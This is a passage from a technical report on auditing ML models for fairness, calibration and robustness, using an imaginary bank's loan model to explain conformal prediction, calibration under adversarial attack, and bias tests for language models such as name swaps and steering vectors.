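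The curves are also weak evidence about hidden causes. In both graphs, race directly influences every input and nothing influences race. A hidden correlation then distorts the equation for test scores by a multiple of the residual for earlier grades. Changing a student's race leaves that residual unchanged, so the distortion is the same for the real and altered records and cancels out. With flexible equations and exact fitting, the unfairness would be zero at every value of p below 1. The unfairness the study measured probably comes from imperfect fitting. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect a misspecified model at small correlations and numerical instability at large ones. A hidden cause that is also related to race could do more harm, but these examples assume there isn't one.

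*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds on fairness measures, allowing for any distribution of the hidden variables that fits the data instead of assuming a particular form. When it applied this method to COMPAS, only one of the measures it tested detected racial bias, with a narrow interval around 25%. That measure was the "spurious effect", the association between race and the score that doesn't come from an effect of race itself. Some people would not call this unfairness, so even a precise estimate can leave open whether the model is fair.

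### When small changes in the data alter an audit

Another way to test individual fairness is to compare each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data. The audit score is the average agreement, where 1 means all the compared predictions match. But rounding or rescaling one input can change who counts as similar, and therefore the score, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

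*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) gives a condition under which small changes to the records can't change a person's audit score. Suppose the audit uses each person's ten nearest neighbors and every record can move by at most ε. The distance between two people can then change by at most 2ε. In the worst case, the tenth neighbor moves 2ε further away and the eleventh moves 2ε closer. If the gap between their distances is more than 4ε, the ten neighbors stay the same, and so does the person's score. For example, if the tenth neighbor is at a distance of 0.30 and the eleventh is at 0.55, the gap is 0.25, so the score can't change for any ε below 0.0625. If the two are equally far away, the theorem gives no guarantee.

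When neighbors do change, the effect on the score is limited. With ten neighbors and agreement measured from 0 to 1, replacing one neighbor changes a person's score by at most 0.1. Suppose the average score is 0.93 and the pass mark is 0.90. The verdict can't change unless an average of at least 0.3 neighbors per person are replaced, for instance one neighbor each for 30% of people.

Maity tested the theory on census, bank marketing and COMPAS data. With ε = 0.05, the gap between neighbors and non-neighbors never shrank by more than 0.047, well below the theoretical limit of 0.20. Neighborhoods were least stable in the COMPAS data. The theory assumes the model's predictions stay fixed, so it suits changes in how the auditor processes the data. The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the model's inputs that change its predictions.

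### Who should choose the sensitivity parameter?

In all these analyses, someone has to decide how large an error is plausible. The developer shouldn't decide alone, because a smaller limit on the error makes it easier for the model to pass. Kilbertus and colleagues leave the judgment to experts in the field, which is sensible as long as the experts don't work for the developer and can point to evidence. The certifier could also require the developer to report the breakdown value, so that readers who disagree about the limit can judge the result themselves.

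The bank can measure how often labels are wrong. Suppose an independent reviewer rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen repayment records and finds 12 wrong. At 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 1.9%. In the earlier example, the finding of equal opportunity would still hold, since 2.5% of records would have to be wrong to produce a 5-point gap. The finding of predictive parity would not, because errors in 1.6% of records are enough to produce a gap that large.

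People missing from the data are harder to study, but the bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, or ask a credit bureau how rejected applicants fared with other lenders. For earlier policies, it could look at what happened to repayment when it changed its interest rates. For a hidden cause, experts can again use measured factors to judge how strong it might be.

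The range tested also needs a justification. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* varied the strength of confounding from 0 to 1.5 for a model that broke a fairness limit of 0.05. Even at 1.5, the lower confidence bound on the violation was about 0.21. The breakdown value is therefore above 1.5, but the paper calls the levels it covers modest, so a stronger confounder might still matter.

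The kind of error in an estimate may affect fairness more than its size. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes a method that depends on an estimate of each person's underlying ability. Random noise in the estimate hardly affected fairness, and measured unfairness stayed below 0.05. When the estimate absorbed bias from other inputs, unfairness at first grew in proportion to the amount absorbed, then leveled off. An expert who is asked only how accurate the estimate is could therefore answer correctly without revealing whether its errors make the results unfair.

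Some errors can't be measured because there is no true record to compare with. For example, nobody can check a performance review against an employee's real quality. The limit is then a value judgment, much like the choice of an acceptable failure rate, and a regulator is better placed to make it than the company that wants the certificate.

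## How are a model's stated uncertainties tested?

Suppose the imaginary bank's model gives an applicant an 8% chance of default. Part of the uncertainty is noise in the world, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. Of a hundred people with the same records, about eight will lose a job or fall ill and stop paying, and nothing in the records shows which eight. Another part, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned. It may have been trained on so few similar people that a different sample of training data would have produced 4% or 12%. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

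The two standard tests, calibration and coverage, compare the model's stated uncertainties with actual outcomes. They don't separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which requires a different analysis.

### Calibration error

To measure calibration, testers usually sort cases into bins by predicted probability. In each bin they compare the average prediction with the share of cases in which the event happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

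ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Suppose the bank tests its model on 1,000 past loans:

| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Average prediction | Defaulted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 600 | 5% | 42 (7%) | 2 points |
| 10% to 20% | 300 | 14% | 36 (12%) | 2 points |
| Above 20% | 100 | 30% | 40 (40%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points. If the bank puts all the loans in one bin, the average prediction is 10.2%, the observed frequency is 11.8% and the error falls to 1.6 points, because the overestimate in the middle row cancels part of the underestimates in the others. Opposite errors can also cancel within a single bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If half the applicants in a bin had a predicted risk of 2% and defaulted 8% of the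 time, and the other half had a predicted risk of 8% and defaulted 2% of the time, the bin's gap would be zero.

Very narrow bins can instead make calibration error look too high. If a bin holds ten applicants who each have a true 10% chance of default, and the model predicts exactly that, the observed default rate will still differ from 10% by an average of 7 percentage points through chance alone. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *V-ECE* that binned estimates tend to be too high for this sort of reason. A pass mark for calibration error, such as the 0.10 in the kidney disease study, therefore needs a fixed set of bins.

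Calibration error without bins is unstable in another way. Suppose half of all applicants default and the model gives everyone a 50% chance of default, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it then gives 50.1% to those who will default and 49.9% to those who will repay. Everyone scored 50.1% defaults and nobody scored 49.9% does, so the calibration error jumps from 0 to 49.9 points, although each score moved by only 0.1 points. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) describes a more stable measure, the average distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model, which is at most 0.1 points in this example.

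The same instability makes the error impossible to estimate reliably without further assumptions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this result for models that can output any probability in some interval. A finite sample rarely contains two people with exactly the same score, so testers can't tell whether every person has a 50% chance of default or whether certain default and certain repayment alternate rapidly as the score changes. For scores near 50%, the squared calibration error is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them, however large the sample. The bank could avoid the problem by rounding every score to one of ten fixed values and checking the default rate at each.

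Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure of calibration that needs no bins. They sort people by score, multiply each person's error (the outcome minus the prediction) by the next person's error, and average the products. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the average is zero, apart from chance. If the model predicts about a 5% chance of default for people who default 9% of the time, the expected product is 0.04², or 0.0016.

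The test can catch patterns that bins would hide, but it is poor at detecting simple errors like this one. With 1,000 applicants, the version that is valid for finite samples flags a problem only if the average product exceeds about 0.008, and lowering that threshold to 0.0016 takes about 16,000 applicants. A certifier should count defaults first, because that would expose the problem with 1,000 applicants, where 90 defaults instead of the expected 50 is almost six standard errors too many.

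### Proper scoring rules

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If 11.8% of applicants default and the model predicts an 11.8% risk of default for everyone, its calibration error is zero. But a bank that rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 10% would reject every applicant.

Proper scoring rules penalize such a model. A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the model states p, the expected penalty is

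q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Taking q as the frequency of default among people with the same score, the first term measures miscalibration and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. Suppose half the applicants have a 2% chance of default and half have an 18% chance:

| Predictions | Miscalibration | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
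| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 2% and 18% | 0 | 0.0836 | 0.0836 |
| 4% and 20% | 0.0004 | 0.0836 | 0.0840 |

The last model scores better than the first, even though it is wrong by 2 points for everyone and the first is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is hard to interpret alone because rare events automatically produce low scores. If only 1% of applicants default, a model that predicts a 1% risk for everyone scores 0.0099. A requirement should therefore be based on how much the model improves on such a constant forecast.

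Berta and colleagues use the same decomposition to estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to the model's predictions on part of the test data, then measure how much it lowers the score on the rest. For the last model in the table, the best correction subtracts 2 points and lowers the score by 0.0004, and this reduction is the squared calibration error. They also extend the method to absolute errors.

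An imperfect correction recovers only part of the error, so the estimate is too low on average. Chatterjee and Barber's measure is also, on average, no higher than the squared calibration error. Both methods can show that a model is badly calibrated, but a low value doesn't prove it is well calibrated. A certificate needs an upper limit on the error, just as a fairness certificate needs one on the disparity.

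### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has guaranteed coverage. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For the loan model and a 90% target it works like this:

1. The bank sets aside 1,000 past loans that the model didn't train on, called the calibration set.
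2. For each loan, it computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicted a 5% chance of default, the score is 0.05 if the applicant repaid and 0.95 if they defaulted.
3. It sorts the scores and takes number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of loans and α is the allowed error rate. Here that is the 901st smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
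4. For a new applicant, the set includes every outcome whose score would be at most 0.80, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 20%. An applicant with a 5% chance of default gets "repay". One with a 30% chance gets both outcomes.

The method works because a new applicant from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,001 scores. The chance of ranking in the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The argument requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. The model doesn't have to be good, although a bad one will produce larger sets.

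The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and the bank has only one. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage from a single calibration set. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points, so about one calibration set in six gives coverage below 89.1%. With 100 cases, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. A certifier who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% could require the bank to use the 916th of the 1,000 scores instead of the 901st.

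The guarantee is also an average over people. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and the 99 loans with scores above 0.80 are all defaults that the model had given a probability below 20%. The sets then contain the true outcome for all 850 borrowers who repaid but for only 51 of the 150 who defaulted. Coverage is 90.1% overall but 34% among defaulters, the people the bank most needs to identify. The bank could fix this by calibrating repaid and defaulted loans separately, but many more sets would then include "default". Coverage and set size can also differ between demographic groups.

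### Calibration under attack

An attacker can change a model's stated confidence without changing its decisions. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* that this matters to a lender that uses predicted risk to set interest rates. The lender's accuracy figures would look normal while it underpriced its loans.

Researchers attacked image classifiers without changing the predicted labels. The most damaging attack lowers the probability of the true label, which makes the model less confident when it is right and usually more confident when it is wrong. For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value raised the calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%. An adversarially trained classifier started with a larger error but was more stable, going from 9.03% to 13.54% under its worst attack.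 Another attack raised the model's confidence in its own predictions. Because the adversarially trained model had been underconfident, this attack cut its error to 0.91%, which would have looked like an improvement to someone monitoring calibration error.

Emde and colleagues find the worst case using randomized smoothing, which can also guarantee that a prediction's confidence stays between a lower and an upper limit. The Brier score is worst when every correct prediction is at its lower limit and every wrong one is at its upper limit, so the worst score can be calculated exactly. Suppose a model makes three correct predictions with 90% confidence and one wrong prediction with 60% confidence. Scored on whether each prediction is correct, its Brier score is (3 × 0.1² + 0.6²)/4, or about 0.10. If an attacker can lower confidence in the correct predictions to 80% and raise confidence in the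 wrong one to 75%, the worst score is (3 × 0.2² + 0.75²)/4, or about 0.17.

The binned calibration error is harder to bound because the attacker can also move predictions between bins so that errors stop canceling. Emde and colleagues search for the worst arrangement with a numerical optimizer. It found larger errors than two simpler methods, but there is no proof that it found the largest, so their "approximate certified calibration error" is the result of a strong attack and not a guarantee. The binned error is guaranteed not to exceed the square root of the Brier score, but this limit is crude, since a worst-case Brier score of 0.087 only limits the calibration error to 29.5%.

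The table shows the best results on CIFAR-10 for models whose certified accuracy was within 3 points of the highest. The paper's own method, calibration training, trains the model on inputs altered to damage its calibration.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error found, adversarial training | Worst calibration error found, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 9.97% |
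| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.07% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 41.32% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 47.08% |

On ImageNet, calibration training improved results by only 1–2%. The calibration figures also exclude the least stable predictions, those that smoothing couldn't certify at the given radius. An average error above 40 points makes a model's stated confidence almost useless, so for now a useful limit on calibration under attack seems possible only for very small changes to the input.

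### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal coverage also fails under attack, because an altered input no longer comes from the same population as the calibration set. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 and proposed the first robust version of conformal prediction.

The usual remedy is to include any answer that might have been in the set before the attack. Massena and colleagues identify these answers using a Lipschitz constant, L. If a change of size ε can move a score by at most Lε, the robust set contains every answer whose score is at most the threshold plus Lε. In the loan example, L = 2 and ε = 0.05 would raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, so the set would include every outcome with a probability of at least 10%. For an applicant with a 12% chance of default,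 the set previously contained only "repay" but would now contain both outcomes.

On ImageNet, with a 90% coverage target and image changes of total length 0.02, the method's prediction sets contained 111 of the 1,000 classes on average, too many to be much help in identifying what is in a photo. The sets included the correct class 97.4% of the time, so they were larger than the target required. A rival method based on 1,024 noisy copies of each image returned all 1,000 classes every time and took 7.9 seconds per image instead of 0.012.

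The bank could instead keep its small ordinary sets and find out how far their coverage might fall. Massena and colleagues show how to do this with a fresh sample of labeled cases. For each case, the auditor checks whether the true answer would stay in the set after the worst change of size ε. The share that passes, less a margin for sampling error, is a lower limit on coverage under attack. These limits hold for all values of ε at once, so the auditor can also find the breakdown value, the smallest attack that could push coverage below an acceptable level. The fresh sample is essential because it avoids a subtle mistake, similar to overfitting, that Massena and colleagues found in the earlier guarantee by Gendler and colleagues and in a later one.

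Zargarbashi and colleagues found a way to use random noise with less computation. They add noise once to each calibration case and once to each new input, then run the conformal procedure as usual. If coverage on noisy inputs is β, it stays at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ) after an input is changed by a distance r, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, coverage that is 90% without an attack could drop to 78% under one. To keep 90% under attack, the bank would have to aim for 96.3%.

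The newer method's prediction sets were about as large as those of an earlier method that needs 64 to 128 noisy copies per image. With a large vision model, processing 1,000 ImageNet images took 33 seconds, compared with 71 minutes when using 128 copies per image. But the newer method's sets vary more from one run to the next, so a rejected applicant who reapplied with identical documents might get a different answer. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could also break the guarantee.

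The same group has since applied this approach to robustness certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a method that approves a prediction if a measure that is quick to compute, such as the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the input, exceeds a threshold. They calibrate the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of predictions are approved but changed by an attack. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, certification took one run of the model instead of 1,950 and covered 56% of images instead of 70%. Choosing the label took another 50 runs in both cases.

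These certificates are weaker than the ones described earlier, which apply to each input separately. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the method approves 56% of them, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong. The limit, like the success rates from attack tests, doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose which input to alter.

### Prediction sets under a bounded shift

Coverage can also fail when the population changes. The simplest lower bound on coverage uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any event. If the distance between the calibration population and the new one is at most ρ, coverage is at least 1 − α − ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a result of this form. If the bank can tolerate 85% coverage from sets calibrated at 90%, the breakdown value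 is ρ = 0.05.

This limit is often very conservative. Suppose the share of applicants with short credit histories rises from 20% to 27% and nothing else changes, so ρ is 0.07. The bank is then guaranteed only 83% coverage. But if coverage is 82% for people with short histories and 92% for everyone else, actual coverage falls only from 90% to 89.3%.

Real shifts can also be too large for such a limit to help. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, compared conformal scores before and after the shift. In the tasks where coverage failed catastrophically, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Since ρ must be at least as large as that gap, a prediction set calibrated for 90% coverage would have been guaranteed at most 22%.

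A more detailed approach limits how much more or less common each kind of case can become. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, sort the calibration scores as usual but assume the least favorable weights within the limits. Cases with scores below the threshold count as little as possible, and cases above it count as much as possible. In the simplest version, any combination of applicant and outcome can become up to Γ times as common or Γ times as rare. The threshold is then the kth smallest score, where k is the first number for which

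k / [k + Γ²(n + 1 − k)] ≥ 1 − α

For 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold rises quickly with Γ:

| Largest change in frequency (Γ) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 901st score |
| 1.5 | 954th score |
| 2 | 974th score |
| 3 | 989th score |

If the 974th score in the loan example were 0.93, protecting against a twofold shift would mean including both answers in the set for every applicant with a 7% to 93% chance of default. The bank would approve many of those applicants under its 10% rule, so the sets would no longer help much with its decisions.

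The bank can partly avoid this drawback if it has recent applications, even without knowing who will default. It can estimate how common each kind of applicant has become and weight the calibration cases to match. This corrects for a change in who applies, but not for a recession that makes the same people more likely to default. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own predictions as labels for the new data. On image data, this reduced the loss of coverage but again produced larger sets.

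Jin and colleagues developed their method to study whether a treatment helped a particular person. Here, Γ limits how much a hidden factor could have changed the odds of receiving the treatment. Each person's breakdown value is the smallest Γ at which the predicted range for the effect includes zero. In data on a program meant to change students' attitudes to learning, 20% of students had breakdown values above 1.05 and 7.2% had values above 2, at 90% confidence.

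Jin and colleagues say there is strong evidence that the program helped students in the second group. But their method guarantees only that, if Γ is at most 2, it wrongly flags no more than 10% of all students. It flagged 7.2%, so every flag could be a mistake without violating the guarantee. They acknowledge that conclusions about a selected group need a separate method.

### Splitting uncertainty among its sources

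To measure ignorance, developers can retrain a model several times on different samples of data and see how much its predictions vary. If p is one model's prediction and p̄ is the average over all the models, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first part of the variance is due to noise and the second to ignorance. Suppose three versions of the loan model give the same applicant a 4%, 8% and 12% chance of default. The total variance is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The variance of the predictions, which is the part due to ignorance, is 0.0011, or only 1.4% of the total, yet one of the three models would reject this applicant. The bank should therefore also look at the range of predictions, because a small share of the variance can still determine a decision, as with the Sobol index of a protected attribute.

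Sobol indices can divide epistemic uncertainty further. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues, 2025) does this for generative flow networks, which build objects in steps and learn to favor those with a high reward. In one experiment, the network chose the catalyst, base, aryl halide and additive for a chemical reaction. The reward was the yield predicted by a model trained on only 30% of 4,599 measured reactions. Different samples of reactions produced different predictors, and therefore different recommendations.

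Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with its own predictor, and summarized the differences between predictors in five numbers. They then fitted a polynomial that predicts the network's choices from those numbers. As in the study of weld images, the Sobol indices can be calculated directly from the polynomial's coefficients. The variance of the choice, measured on a logarithmic scale of probability ratios, was about 71 for the catalyst and 179 for the additive. They conclude that a chemist can trust the recommended catalyst but should run more experiments before relying on the additive.

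The evidence for this ranking is limited. The five numbers capture only 30.1% of the variation between predictors, and the polynomial has 56 coefficients, more than the number of networks used to fit it. On 100 further networks, its 95% ranges covered 97% to 100% of the actual choice probabilities for the first three steps but only 77% for the additive, so the polynomial understates the uncertainty at the step ranked least certain. If the variances are totals over all the options, the additive's variance is also higher partly because there are 24 additives and only four catalysts.

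A low variance also doesn't prove that a recommendation is right. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues interpret a stable choice of catalyst as a real chemical signal, and the choice agrees with established chemistry. But all 50 predictors were trained on samples of the same data set. If the laboratory had mismeasured every reaction with one catalyst, all the predictors would have reproduced the error, and the variance would have been just as low.

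## Do the same checks work on large language models?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. Suppose the imaginary bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads each application as text and answers "good risk" or "bad risk". The current American guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so it would not cover how to test the new model.

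Tests of image classifiers allow each pixel to change by a fixed amount, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for text. "I have never missed a payment" and "I have now missed a payment" differ by a few letters and mean opposite things, while a complete rewording can keep the same meaning. A person or another model also has to judge open-ended answers. A general-purpose model has no single task, so it has no natural population of inputs on which to measure its accuracy.

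Exact verification is also infeasible. The transformers in the 2026 verification competition had at most 76,000 parameters, and even a small language model has about 100,000 times as many. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) write that verifiers lose precision as models grow and need access to parameters that many companies keep secret. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens. Some of these will always produce bad answers, so the researchers certify how often a model fails instead of trying to prove that it never does.

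### How much does wording matter?

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Over 53 tasks, with ten random but equivalent formats each, the median difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. In the worst case, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 varied by 76 points. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, it trailed by at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time.

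Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Rigid scoring methods look for an answer in a fixed form and can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation, so it probably means 1.7.)

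Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this for average accuracy but not for individual answers. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. If a model used for lending behaved this way, an applicant's loan could depend on the template even though average accuracy was stable.

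*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem in newer models. Adding irrelevant statements to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-5, reordering the premises lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but rewriting them lowered it by a further 11.2 points.

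The damage varies widely between tests. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that changes that preserve meaning can lower average performance by up to about 21%, although typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by only about 2%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos cut the accuracy of the older GPT-4o from 90% to 70% on 100 school mathematics problems. Larger models are not reliably more stable, and in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) they were less stable than smaller models of the same family. A certifier therefore has to test the exact model the bank will use, and should count changed decisions as well as measure accuracy.

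### A bound for random changes to a prompt

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive limits on how far random changes, such as typos, can move a model's scores. Suppose a tester has m prompts. Let C be the largest average shift in the score for any of them, and V the largest variance of the change in score. If each prompt is randomly altered once, then with probability at least 1 − φ no score moves by more than

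ε = C + √(Vm/φ)

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "good risk", C = 0.5, V = 0.01 and φ = 0.05. For one prompt, the limit is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so an applicant whose score is more than 0.95 from the cutoff keeps the same decision with at least 95% probability. For 100 prompts at once, the limit rises to about 5.0, and few applicants might have scores that far from the cutoff.

Another version uses the Lipschitz constant γ and assumes that each of n input numbers changes by at most c:

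ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

This adds nothing if distances are Euclidean. The whole change then has length at most c√n, so the ordinary Lipschitz bound already guarantees that the score moves by at most cγ√n, which is always smaller.

The attention to C is the more useful part of the work. If typos push every applicant's score toward "bad risk", the bank can correct for this by adding a constant to the score, without retraining the model. This doesn't help if typos lower strong applicants' scores and raise weak applicants' scores. Zhou and colleagues tried such corrections on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that they worked on only some tasks. The corrections avoid the many extra runs that randomized smoothing needs, but a certifier would still have to estimate C and V from samples. The limits also don't cover an attacker who chooses the wording.

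### Does a swapped name reveal bias?

The usual fairness test for a language model changes a name or a gendered word in the prompt and counts how many answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why this count should be compared with the number of answers that change after a paraphrase. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, while paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%.

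They therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text, because longer edits change more answers. They applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exaggerated language and none for gender.

This doesn't prove that the models treat men and women equally. If we treat the two rates for DeepSeek-R1 as independent, changing the gender could still alter answers up to about 3.5 percentage points more often than a paraphrase does, at 95% confidence. The triage tests used only 100 cases. Under a rule that requires the developer to prove compliance, the verdict could well be "insufficient information". A model that changes 14% of its medical answers after a harmless paraphrase also has a robustness problem, whether or not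 it is fair.

The direction of the changes is more informative, since noise should push answers both ways. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance could explain. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. A certifier would overstate this bias by looking only at statistical significance, and might miss it by looking only at changed answers.

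### Changing gender inside the model

A swap test covers only the words the auditor thinks of changing. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead change the model's internal representation of gender or race. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The method assumes that a direction in the space of activations, called a steering vector, corresponds to a concept such as gender.

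To find the gender vector, they run the model on sentences containing gender stereotypes and average the activations, giving more weight to sentences that the model associates more strongly with one sex. They then take a test case that doesn't state the person's gender, remove any gender signal left in its activations h, and add a chosen amount of the vector v:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here ρ is the strength of the existing signal, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The sensitivity score is the slope of a line fitted to the model's outputs as λ changes. A certifier could require the score to stay below a set limit.

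Cyberey and colleagues tested four kinds of decision:

- whether to convict a defendant, or impose the death penalty, given only a transcript of something the defendant said
- whether each of 1,000 German loan applicants is a good or bad credit risk
- whether to admit an applicant to a university
- which answer to a medical exam question is correct

They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, along with models specialized in law, finance and medicine. For admissions and medicine, most differences between groups were below 1 percentage point with either method. The credit results differed more. The table shows how much each method changed the predicted probability of bad credit, in percentage points, with negative numbers favoring women.

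| Model | Steering | Stating the applicant's gender | Adding a strongly gendered name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama-3.1-8B. Cyberey and colleagues argue that the results for names confirm the dependence that steering detected. This is reasonable evidence, but the columns use different scales. The steering score is the change per unit of λ, so moving from the masculine end to the feminine end would change the output by about twice the score. The name results also depend heavily on the choice of names. When the test included every name whose bearers are at least 90% one sex, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B shrank from 4.26 to 1.26 points. Names can also suggest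 age or ethnicity, so the larger gap may not be due to gender alone.

The courtroom results conflict more seriously. Stating in the prompt that the defendant was Black lowered the conviction rate by 6 to 15 points, depending on the model, while steering toward the Black end of the race vector raised it by 2 to 20. For Saul-7B, the legal model, the steering score was 19.7 with a vector derived from dialect and 4.6 with one derived from texts about racial identity. Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because their two vectors never showed bias in opposite directions, whereas the two ways of changing the prompt often did. But two internal measures can give consistent results without predicting how the model will treat real defendants. If the deployed model's input would include the defendant's race, stating race in the prompt is closer to actual use.

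Steering gender might also disturb what the model has learned about an applicant's finances. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues calculated first-order Sobol indices, the share of the variance in the predictions due to each input alone. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with steering by the gendered-language vector:

| Input | No gender or name | Gender stated | Name added | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
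| Employment duration | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Credit history | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Checking account | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Savings | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Across all four models, steering changed these indices by at most 0.01, stating the gender by at most 0.02 and adding a name by up to 0.07. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering isolates gender well. However, the indices can't detect an important error, a gender vector that also contains a little "creditworthiness". Steering with such a vector would raise or lower everyone's score by a similar amount, which leaves every share of the variance unchanged. For the other three models, the five largest indices add up to between 1.05 and 1.15, which is impossible with independent inputs. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are correlated.

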